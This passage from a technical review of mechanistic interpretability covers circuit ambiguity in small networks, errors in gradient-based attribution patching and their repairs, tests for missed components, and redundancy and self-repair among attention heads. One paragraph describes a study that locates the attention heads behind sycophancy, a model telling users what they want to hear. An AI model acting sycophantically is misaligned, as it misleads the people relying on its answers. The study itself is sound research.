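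Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* gives a different reply, defending decomposition itself. He agrees that parts of complex systems often lack a fixed function, but argues that they can still have a definite one in a given context. His example is MT, a visual area of the brain that neuroscientists long described as a motion detector. About 94 per cent of its cells also respond selectively to depth, and stimulating the area can alter an animal's judgements of depth. Burnston concludes that MT represents motion in some contexts and depth in others. In his view, the brain is decomposable as long as researchers can say what each area does within a context and the areas differ in their patterns of functions across contexts.

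Burnston's position suits neural networks well, because patching already measures a component's effect on a particular prompt pair. It also requires much more work, since researchers would need a new set of tests for every context that might change a component's function. Silberstein and Chemero's argument is harder to apply, because it concerns brains and because case studies such as Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small suggest that some behaviours of language models divide into steps that different heads perform. Other behaviours may be closer to the integrated systems that Bechtel and Richardson describe. Complete testing would still be informative for those behaviours, because it could show that no division into parts predicts the results.

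### Larger networks and incomplete searches

XOR may be an unusually ambiguous task because an explanation has to account for only four inputs. A study of a language model can use thousands of prompts, each of which may rule out some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested two changes that make small networks slightly more like large ones, with conflicting results.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. A network with five neurons in each hidden layer has 40 connections and about 10¹² possible subsets of them, so the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components. The circuit-first counts for the larger networks are therefore underestimates. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation,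 and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match with an algorithm.

Training the networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the networks had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. The number fell as the researchers went from one gate to four, then levelled off. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the experiments do not show whether size or the number of tasks would have the stronger effect.

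Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a few layers of three. They found 3,209 working circuits in the small final section and reasoned that if the first section contains any working circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209. Their reasoning is correct, but all the ambiguity they counted is in a section about as small as the XOR network, so it is weak evidence about large layers. They accept that language models may behave differently, and ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

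Stricter standards would leave fewer explanations in networks of any size. Méloux and colleagues judged circuits by whether the answer was right, so a circuit could pass even if its output was much closer to the borderline than the full network's. Requiring the outputs to be nearly equal would eliminate some of the 85 circuits. The strictest version of this standard, though, would leave only the full network, which is unique but useless as an explanation. Requiring the smallest possible circuit doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, as the graph with two triangles showed.

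In a large network, researchers may never discover that more than one explanation fits. Méloux and colleagues knew about all 85 circuits only because they could check every candidate, whereas a program such as ACDC returns one circuit per run. An incomplete search can therefore make an ambiguous network look as if it has a single explanation. None of the works discussed here makes this point directly, but it follows from their results. Computational cost thus matters even to people who think complete testing would not settle the explanation, because without enough computing they cannot tell how many explanations remain.

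Counting all the sufficient circuits is intractable in general, but showing that there is more than one can be much easier. Any other sufficient circuit that does not contain all of the first must lack at least one of its components. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, researchers could therefore run 26 more searches, each excluding a different one of its 26 heads. A single success would prove that the circuit is not unique. If all 26 searches failed, the circuit might be unique, or the search method might have missed the alternatives.

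## Where gradient estimates fail, and whether the failures can be detected

Researchers who rank components by gradient-based estimates and patch only the top-ranked ones can miss components with a large true effect but a small estimate. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives, saturation and cancellation, and their improved version of attribution patching, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

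### Saturation

When an attention head compares a query with keys, a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes only one key, the weight of that key follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

weight = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is the key's score relative to the scores of the other keys.

Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt, so the key receives 99.8 per cent of the head's attention. Patching the key lowers s to −2 and its attention weight to 0.12, a change of about −0.88. The curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02. This estimate is about 45 times too small, and an error of this size can place a key far down the ranking even when the head depends on it almost completely.

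Kramár and colleagues repair this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what happens afterwards. For a patched query or key, the estimate becomes

estimate = Σ (new weight − old weight) · ∂L/∂weight

where the sum covers every attention weight that the patch changes. In the example, the formula multiplies the gradient by the true change of −0.88. A simple way of doing this for all keys would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. The researchers found one that grows with the square, as attention itself does, so the repair takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.

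The AtP\* paper tested its repair for attention saturation on Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys that greatly changed the attention weights when patched, as expected from saturation. The repair removed many of these false negatives and accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement on attention components.

### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, giving −0.999, the estimated total is 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

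The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, and each time blocks the gradient that flows through that layer. In a network with D layers, the final estimate is

estimate(c) = (1 / (D − 1)) · Σ_ℓ |estimate of c with layer ℓ blocked|

The divisor is D − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network has 36 layers, like Pythia-12B, and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any one of the other 34 gives 0.001. The result is 1.034 / 35, or about 0.03. This is still below the true effect of 0.10 but about 30 times the original estimate, which may rank the component high enough for researchers to patch it.

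For Pythia-12B, GradDrop needs 36 backward passes, which take about as much computation as 72 forward passes. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves this. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of components, so it is negligible compared with what a sweep of neurons requires.

On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the neurons that basic attribution patching had most seriously missed. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. It was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three most significant neurons that GradDrop recovered, against a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The two high ratios fit the explanation because they require indirect effects to offset most of the direct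 effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel. Two of its indirect effects may have opposed each other instead. GradDrop could also correct that, but the ratio can't show whether it happened.

Cancellation depends on the exact prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair, but for many pairs they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and basic attribution patching for neurons.

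### A bound on the largest missed effect

Neither repair guarantees that AtP\* has found every important component, so Kramár and colleagues designed a test for those it may have missed. They set aside the components that AtP\* ranks highest (1,024 in their experiments) and patch random subsets of the others, as in subsampling. If effects roughly add up, they can estimate a component's own effect by taking the average effect of the subsets that contained it, m₊, and subtracting the average effect of those that did not, m₋.

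When each run patches a subset of the components, every run provides information about every component. If each subset contains 1 per cent of the components, 10,000 runs patch each component about 100 times, however many components there are. This method can put an upper bound on the size of the largest effect, whereas patching randomly chosen components one at a time can only put an upper bound on the share of components with large effects.

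The calculation uses Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two samples that may vary by different amounts. For each component, the researchers test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ, using the statistic

t = (θ − |m₊ − m₋|) / s

where s is the standard error of the difference. A high t means that the measured difference is too far below θ for an effect of that size to be plausible. To conclude that no remaining component has an effect as large as θ, they have to reject the hypothesis for every one of them, so the least clear case decides the result. The upper bound is the lowest θ that passes. Suppose the deciding component has a measured difference of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. With a large number of runs, its bounds would be about 0.033 at 90 per cent confidence, 0.043 at 99 per cent and 0.051 at 99.9 per cent.

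Kramár and colleagues calculated bounds at these three levels and compared them with the true effects. On a single prompt pair, the bound identified the largest false negative after fairly few runs. When they averaged over many prompt pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. In that case the test also took much less computation than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair.

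In a very large network, chance alone will make some components look important. If the noise were normally distributed and independent between components, the largest of 2.7 billion measured differences would be about six standard errors from zero even if no component had any effect. A useful bound therefore requires a small standard error, and halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The number of runs needed still grows far more slowly than the number of components.

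The test assumes that the measured effects are approximately unbiased and normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that this was usually true when they checked, but they suggest that bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, might be more reliable, though it would need more computation. The assumption that effects add up is harder to check. If it fails, m₊ − m₋ measures a component's effect while many others are also patched, which may differ from its effect alone. Smaller subsets reduce this bias, but then each component appears in fewer of them. A low bound applies only to the prompts in the test and to components patched one at a time.

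### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Saturation makes the estimate inaccurate because the gradient is taken at a single point. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which averages gradients from several points to avoid this. In the sigmoid example, averaging the gradients at five evenly spaced points (s = −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6) predicts a change of −0.78, much closer to the true −0.88. EAP-IG mixes the two prompts' input vectors in different proportions and calculates gradients for each mixture, so five backward passes are enough to estimate the effect of every edge in the network.

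Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject–verb agreement and matching capitals to countries. They scored edges with edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching, then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where necessary. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the contrasting prompt. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from edge attribution patching, and more faithful on several tasks. Circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both, so estimation errors still reduced faithfulness in those cases.

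Researchers have since adopted EAP-IG for this reason. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which relies on circuits to edit what language models know, uses the method because a fully activated neuron can have a gradient near zero, and leaving out such neurons can break a circuit.

Relevance patching still uses a single backward pass, but it replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its inputs (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). It multiplies the change in a component's value by this coefficient. For an activation function, the coefficient is the output divided by the input, rather than the slope. The method also treats the attention weights and the scaling of the residual stream as constants.

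Relevance patching agreed better with exact patching than attribution patching did in a test on eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The test used 100 prompt pairs from a task in which the model must choose the right name. The difference was especially large for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP layers. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, relevance patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

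This is a large improvement, but researchers need estimates least for MLP layers. GPT-2 Large has only 36 of them, so researchers can patch each layer's output at every position of a short prompt in a few hundred runs. The method also does not correct the errors caused by saturated attention. It holds the attention weights constant, so it would give a score of zero to any query or key, since these affect the output only by changing those weights.

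Benchmarks provide a broader comparison, but they measure how well methods find circuits, which is a different quantity. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of models, tasks and prompt pairs. Methods based on attribution and methods that optimize which parts to keep, such as edge pruning, found circuits better than other approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entries that combined several methods did particularly well, and so did entries that filtered out components with unstable contributions.

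The benchmark measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, and a method can score well even if its estimates for individual components are poor. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested GIM, a gradient correction designed to find faithful circuits. For individual attention heads, GIM's estimates were significantly less accurate than those of ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 model-task combinations.

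### Errors by component and model size

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching in five model families, ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true effect, before and after a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ f″(c(x)) · d².

| Component | Models | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
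| Output of an attention head | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neuron, after its non-linear function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neuron, before its non-linear function | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42–45% | 14% |

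Errors are much larger for coarse components, as both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues expected. For neurons, the errors depend on whether researchers patch the value before or after the non-linear function. Kramár and colleagues patched after it, where the estimates are most accurate, so their good results may not carry over to researchers who patch before it.

The median error can be low even when the estimates for the most important heads are poor. Zhang and Wang also measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error was between 15 and 22 per cent on the task of choosing the right name, and between 42 and 69 per cent on factual prompts, where the contrasting prompt replaced one word fragment at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction, applied in five steps along the path between the two values, lowered the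 error from 20 to 4 per cent on the name task but only from 53 to 49 per cent on factual prompts.

Some of the error in these figures probably has a source other than the gradients. Zhang and Wang also integrated gradients separately for each head, which should reproduce the exact effect with enough points. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17 per cent with 10 points and 18 per cent with 35.

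The error depends more on the task than on model size. On the name task, the error for the top five heads was 18 per cent in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and 20 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. On factual prompts, Pythia-410M had the highest error of any model. Within the Gemma-2 family, the error on factual prompts rose from 52 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 61 per cent with 9 billion, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

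Zhang and Wang also tested their own implementation of AtP\*. On Pythia-410M it reduced the median error from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent for attention heads and from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent for neurons before their non-linear function. But this is a poor test of AtP\*. In the original GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues block every layer in turn, whereas Zhang and Wang describe a version that suppresses gradients from components whose activation moves into a different region of the non-linear function, and that takes no more computation than basic attribution patching. They also patched the outputs of heads, although the softmax repair is for queries and keys.

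### Warning signs of a bad estimate

An estimate would be less dangerous if researchers could tell when not to trust it. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that compares the first term that attribution patching leaves out with the term it keeps:

score(c) = |½ f″(c(x)) · d²| / |estimate(c)|

A high score can identify a saturated component even when the correction doesn't fix the estimate. In the sigmoid example, the missing term is −0.08 and the estimate is −0.02, so the score is 4, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang used. But adding the missing term only changes the estimate to −0.10, while the true change is −0.88. Researchers would still have to patch that component.

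For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. Its score of 1.32 marks that estimate as unreliable, and the correction raises the head to 12th.

The score also gives many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components. Almost two thirds of the flagged components had smaller errors. Dividing by an estimate close to zero produces a high score even when the component does not matter, which probably explains many of the false alarms. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components that the patch changed least. It then ranked an unreliable estimate above a reliable one more than 97 per cent of the time.

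The score can also require a lot of computation. Finding f″ for one component takes extra backward passes, whereas patching that component takes a single forward pass and gives the exact answer. The score saves computation only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe a joint calculation that takes two backward passes per prompt, but such a calculation normally mixes a component's own curvature with its interactions with others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that random probes can separate the two on average, but that interactions add noise that only more probes can reduce.

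### What a few exact measurements reveal

Zhang and colleagues mainly used exact patching to learn about the errors. They studied three MLP layers in each of three models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on the name task, factual prompts and subject–verb agreement. On a single prompt, many neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign. The researchers therefore patched a small sample of neurons with high, medium and low estimates, and added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. They used the rest of their 256 exact measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

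With the same running time, this left 11 to 26 per cent less error than using all the measurements to check the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative. When the researchers instead applied the median error of the top-ranked neurons to the rest, the total error increased in eight of nine settings. Accurate estimates for the components that researchers check are therefore poor evidence that the unchecked estimates are accurate.

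The correction is less useful for finding false negatives. It adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, so a neuron that was far below its neighbours stays far below them. A sample of a few dozen neurons is also unlikely to include a rare neuron whose effect was badly underestimated. On Gemma-2-9B, however, both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in each layer after exactly measuring only about 2 per cent of the layer's 14,336 neurons. This is good evidence for ranking neurons by estimate and then verifying, in a newer model than those Kramár and colleagues tested.

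Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's typical error on some prompts and used it to correct the estimate of that head's average effect on others. This reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent on factual prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent, probably because the researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large.

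### Where exact results run out

These comparisons cover only the components that researchers had enough compute to patch. Zhang and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model by patching only three of its 64 MLP layers, which together contain about 77,000 of its 1.6 million neurons. Their results don't suggest that errors grow suddenly at that size, but they would not reveal a neuron that the gradient estimate missed in the other 61 layers.

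Researchers could still patch every attention head in a model as large as Chinchilla, but for its neurons on a long prompt they have no exact ranking to check their estimates against. They can run the random-subset test, but its bound is only as reliable as the assumption that effects are additive.

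## Whether components must be tested in combination

If the effect of changing several components together always equalled the sum of their separate effects, testing each component once on its own would be enough to predict the result of every joint test. The exponential number of subsets is therefore a problem only to the extent that effects are not additive.

### A case that every single test misses

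Suppose that two components, a and b, both have the value 1, and that the output is min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and their sum. The output is then 1. Removing either component leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays the same, but removing both reduces it to 0. Removing components only one at a time would therefore show no effect for either, even though together they produce the entire output.

Attribution patching gives the same answer, because the output is constant wherever a + b is greater than 1, so the gradient for each component is zero. EAP-IG would do better because it averages the gradients as a and b fall together from 1 to 0 between the two prompts, which gives each component half the credit.

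The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, also gives each component half. It averages what a component adds over all subsets of the others. If v(S) is the output when only the components in S are present, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S that does not contain i. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the components in S come before i when all n components are placed in random order. With two components, a and b, component a comes first half the time and adds 1, and comes second half the time and adds nothing, so its value is ½, as is b's.

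An average of this kind shows that a component matters, but not how it works with the others:

| Output, with a = b = 1 | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (a + b)/2 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The components are interchangeable in the top row, their effects are additive in the middle row, and both are necessary in the bottom row. Researchers need the single and joint results as well as the Shapley values to tell these cases apart.

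### Lesions in combination

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) adapts the Shapley value to lesion experiments, in a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Experimenters disable many combinations of elements, measure performance each time, and calculate each element's contribution and its interactions with others. The paper demonstrates the method on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain.

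Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, compared single lesions with joint ones in a small network that plays an arcade game. They measured the contribution of every node and connection. Single lesions gave a biased picture, and joint lesions revealed contributions that single lesions had missed. A small network built for one game may have much less or much more redundancy than a language model.

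An exact Shapley analysis requires testing every subset of components, so it is feasible only for small sets. Researchers can approximate it by removing components one at a time in a random order. This takes n runs for n components and measures each component's contribution once, with a random set of the others already removed. A thousand such orders for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 144,000 runs, or 144 seconds at a thousand runs a second. For Chinchilla's neurons on a long prompt, each order takes as many runs as a full sweep.

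### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

The best-studied redundancy in a language model is in the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small. Nine of its 26 heads detect that one of the two names in the prompt occurs twice, and where. Four S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that three name movers pay to the repeated name, so that they copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by removing all three name movers at once and measuring which other heads then contributed directly to the answer.

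Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these backups compensate. Removing the three name movers lowers the model's margin for the right name only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

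Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual effect as a head that does nothing. No score that depends only on these quantities in the intact model can distinguish them. Their method therefore tests each of the 141 heads other than the three name movers twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. This takes 284 runs per prompt, including two reference runs, whereas testing all pairs takes 10,296. The second test captures the combined result of all interactions between a head and the name movers, without separating them.

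This ranking placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best score from the intact model, a version of AtP\*, did so 67 per cent of the time, and EAP-IG 58 per cent. But the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent.

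Comparing patches in opposite directions requires no such knowledge. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, both ways. Inserting its original value into a run on a contrasting sentence raised the margin by 2.58, but replacing that value in a run on the original sentence lowered the margin by only 0.29. In the worked case, the corresponding figures for a are 1 and 0. The difference measures an interaction:

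interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

In Y, the first number is 1 if the component has its original value and 0 if it has the contrasting one, and the second number indicates the same for the rest of the run. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the worked case and −2.28 for the name mover. Calculating it for every head in GPT-2 small on one prompt pair takes 290 runs, two patched runs per head plus two unpatched runs. The result does not identify which other components are involved.

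Four of the eight backups behave like name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the network. Removing the name movers changed the effect of three of these four by at most 0.02, although these traits had made all four look like substitutes for the name movers. Among the other backups, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 2 in layer 11 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

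Joint effects also involve heads outside the circuit. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact and subtract about 1.1 when its outputs are replaced. Testing those heads only in the intact model would therefore give the wrong sign for their effect when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

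### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This also happened in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

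Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that nothing switches on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the total effect. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, from λ = 1, its normal value, to λ = −1, its value on a statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the judgement, and found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

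contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed coefficient. A component with a negative γ already opposes the core in the intact model. Weakening the core weakens this opposition, which makes the component look like a backup. Of 81 later components, 68 responded to the core, 52 of them by opposing it. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

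The same account fits seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small. It would also explain why head 2 in layer 11 harms the intact model but helps the damaged one. It is less obviously right for a head that has almost no effect until the name movers are removed.

The two accounts imply different numbers of tests. To find a component that switches on, researchers must create the conditions that activate it. Proportional responses also make effects non-additive, but in a predictable way. Suppose c adds 1 to the output and also causes a later component r to subtract 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Removing c lowers the output by 0.5, and removing r raises it by 0.5. These effects sum to zero, but removing both components lowers the output by 0.5. This result can be predicted from the coefficient of −0.5 with which r responds to c. If every response in GPT-2 small were proportional, with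 one coefficient per pair of heads, at most 10,296 coefficients would describe how the heads affect one another, and researchers could calculate the effect of removing any subset. However, Ahmad and colleagues found that real responses level off when the signal goes well beyond its natural range.

### Joint effects in other tasks and models

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. Removing any single attention head made no significant difference on most examples, so the researchers estimated the heads' importance from runs that removed 75 per cent of them at once. They also varied this share and found that removing more than half the heads at a time let them explain the behaviour equally well with fewer heads.

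*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one of three types, removing the ten most important heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of removing each separately, which is close to additive. For the other two types, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48. These ratios are hard to interpret because the paper measured effects with KL divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after the change. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally in the same direction, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one, or twice the sum, even though the shifts add exactly.

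The clearest evidence for treating components separately comes from *Perturbation Probing* (2026), which tested 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs among the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy, and across prompts their sum correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with the shortfall in the single-neuron measurements. This supports ranking those neurons by their individual effects. The test cannot rule out backups, because every neuron in it had a large effect of its own.

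The size of the departure from additivity also depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each direction of patching and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word. It was 0.51 for choosing the right name when the contrasting sentence contained three unrelated names, and 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium. They explain this mathematically by showing that the interaction grows with the distance between the two prompts' internal values and with the curvature of the network's response. More similar prompts reduce interactions, but they can also hide relevant components. When the contrasting sentence swapped the names, none of the circuit's four induction heads still ranked among the top 26 under patching in the original run.

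### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers about the same component, and redundancy is enough to cause this even if all effects add up exactly. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves it for an idealized network in which each component adds a term to a score, and the answer depends on whether the score is positive. Let cᵢ(x) be the term that component i adds on prompt x. If researchers run prompt x_B and take replacement values from prompt x_A, the score changes by

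patching: cᵢ(x_A) − cᵢ(x_B)

ablation: −cᵢ(x_B)

Suppose two components each add −0.5 to the score on x_B and 1 on x_A, and nothing else affects the score. The score on x_B is then −1. Patching in one component's value from x_A raises the score to 0.5 and reverses the answer. Ablating one component raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. A researcher might conclude from patching that either component can control the answer, and from ablation that neither is necessary. Both measurements are correct, so a conflict between them does not prove that one component has compensated for another.

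Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. In the main task, the network reads a short list of keys and values and must return the value for one key. A marker shows whether the prompt gives the key directly or in a fixed code. In one of these networks, patching a single MLP layer reversed 85 per cent of answers, but ablating the same layer left 57 per cent correct.

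In another of the networks, ablating a single component gave a misleading result. With one attention head removed, the network still answered 96 per cent of coded prompts correctly, but on 93 per cent of direct prompts it treated the key as coded and gave the corresponding wrong answer. When Khemais also removed the MLP in the same layer, the network answered 99.7 per cent of direct prompts correctly and misread 97.7 per cent of coded ones.

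A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), made similar comparisons in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all five cases, patching and ablating the same components gave results that differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where a patch that fully restores the original behaviour scores 1. The disagreement therefore occurs outside synthetic tasks, but five cases in one model are too few to establish how common it is.

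### The reply from near-decomposability

Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly across subsystems. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms, so over a short period an engineer can study each room separately.

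If a network's components fall into independent groups, researchers need to test combinations only within each group. Suppose the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small fell into 12 independent groups of 12. Each group would have 4,096 subsets, so testing them all would take 49,152 runs, or about 49 seconds at a thousand runs a second. Testing every subset of the 144 heads together would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs.

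There is some evidence for such an organization. McGrath and colleagues found that layers are fairly loosely coupled, since ablating one layer usually affected only a few later layers. But researchers must identify the groups before they can use them, and there are about 8 × 10¹³⁶ ways to divide 144 heads into 12 groups of 12.

One way to find groups is to look at the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compared what each head can write to the residual stream with what each later head can read from it, and used this to sort the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One community has 30 heads, including the five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating those five removed 60.8 per cent of the model's ability to copy from a random sequence, while ablating all 30 removed 94.7 per cent. Ablating comparable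 random sets typically removed about 2 per cent. The other 25 heads have little effect individually, so a sweep that ablated one head at a time would have missed most of what they do together.

The communities in the same map are far from being 12 small independent groups. One has 30 heads, and therefore about a billion subsets. It also contains only two of the three name movers, which all do the same job in the indirect-object circuit, so at least one important joint effect crosses its boundary. Analyzing the weights can miss such effects because components may interact without communicating. In the worked case, a and b send each other nothing, and their effects combine only at the output.

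Researchers would therefore have to test whether the groups are independent. With 12 groups of 12 heads, testing all 9,504 pairs of heads from different groups takes about ten seconds. But testing pairs is not always enough. If the output is min(1, a + b + c) and all three components equal 1, removing any two of them changes nothing. If each component is in a different group, every test within a group and every test of a pair across groups would show no effect.

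Weak interactions can also add up. If each of the 9,504 pairs contributed just 0.001 in the same direction, the total would be 9.5, almost four times the margin by which GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one. Simon claimed only that interactions between subsystems are weak, which is a good reason to ignore them when a few components change, but a much weaker reason when dozens do.

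### How many components interact at once

The number of runs needed for a complete test depends on the largest number of components that interact at once. If no more than four heads interacted at once in GPT-2 small, testing every combination of up to four would take about 18 million runs per prompt pair, or five hours at a thousand runs a second. Researchers could calculate the effect of any larger combination from those results.

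Existing measurements do not establish how many components must be tested together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found non-zero interactions, of up to 0.50 logits, in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that supply it with information. The extra damage from removing all 11 name movers and backups could come entirely from pairwise interactions like these, or partly from interactions among larger groups. Redundancy is a reason to expect the larger interactions, since removing interchangeable components may have no effect until the last one is gone.

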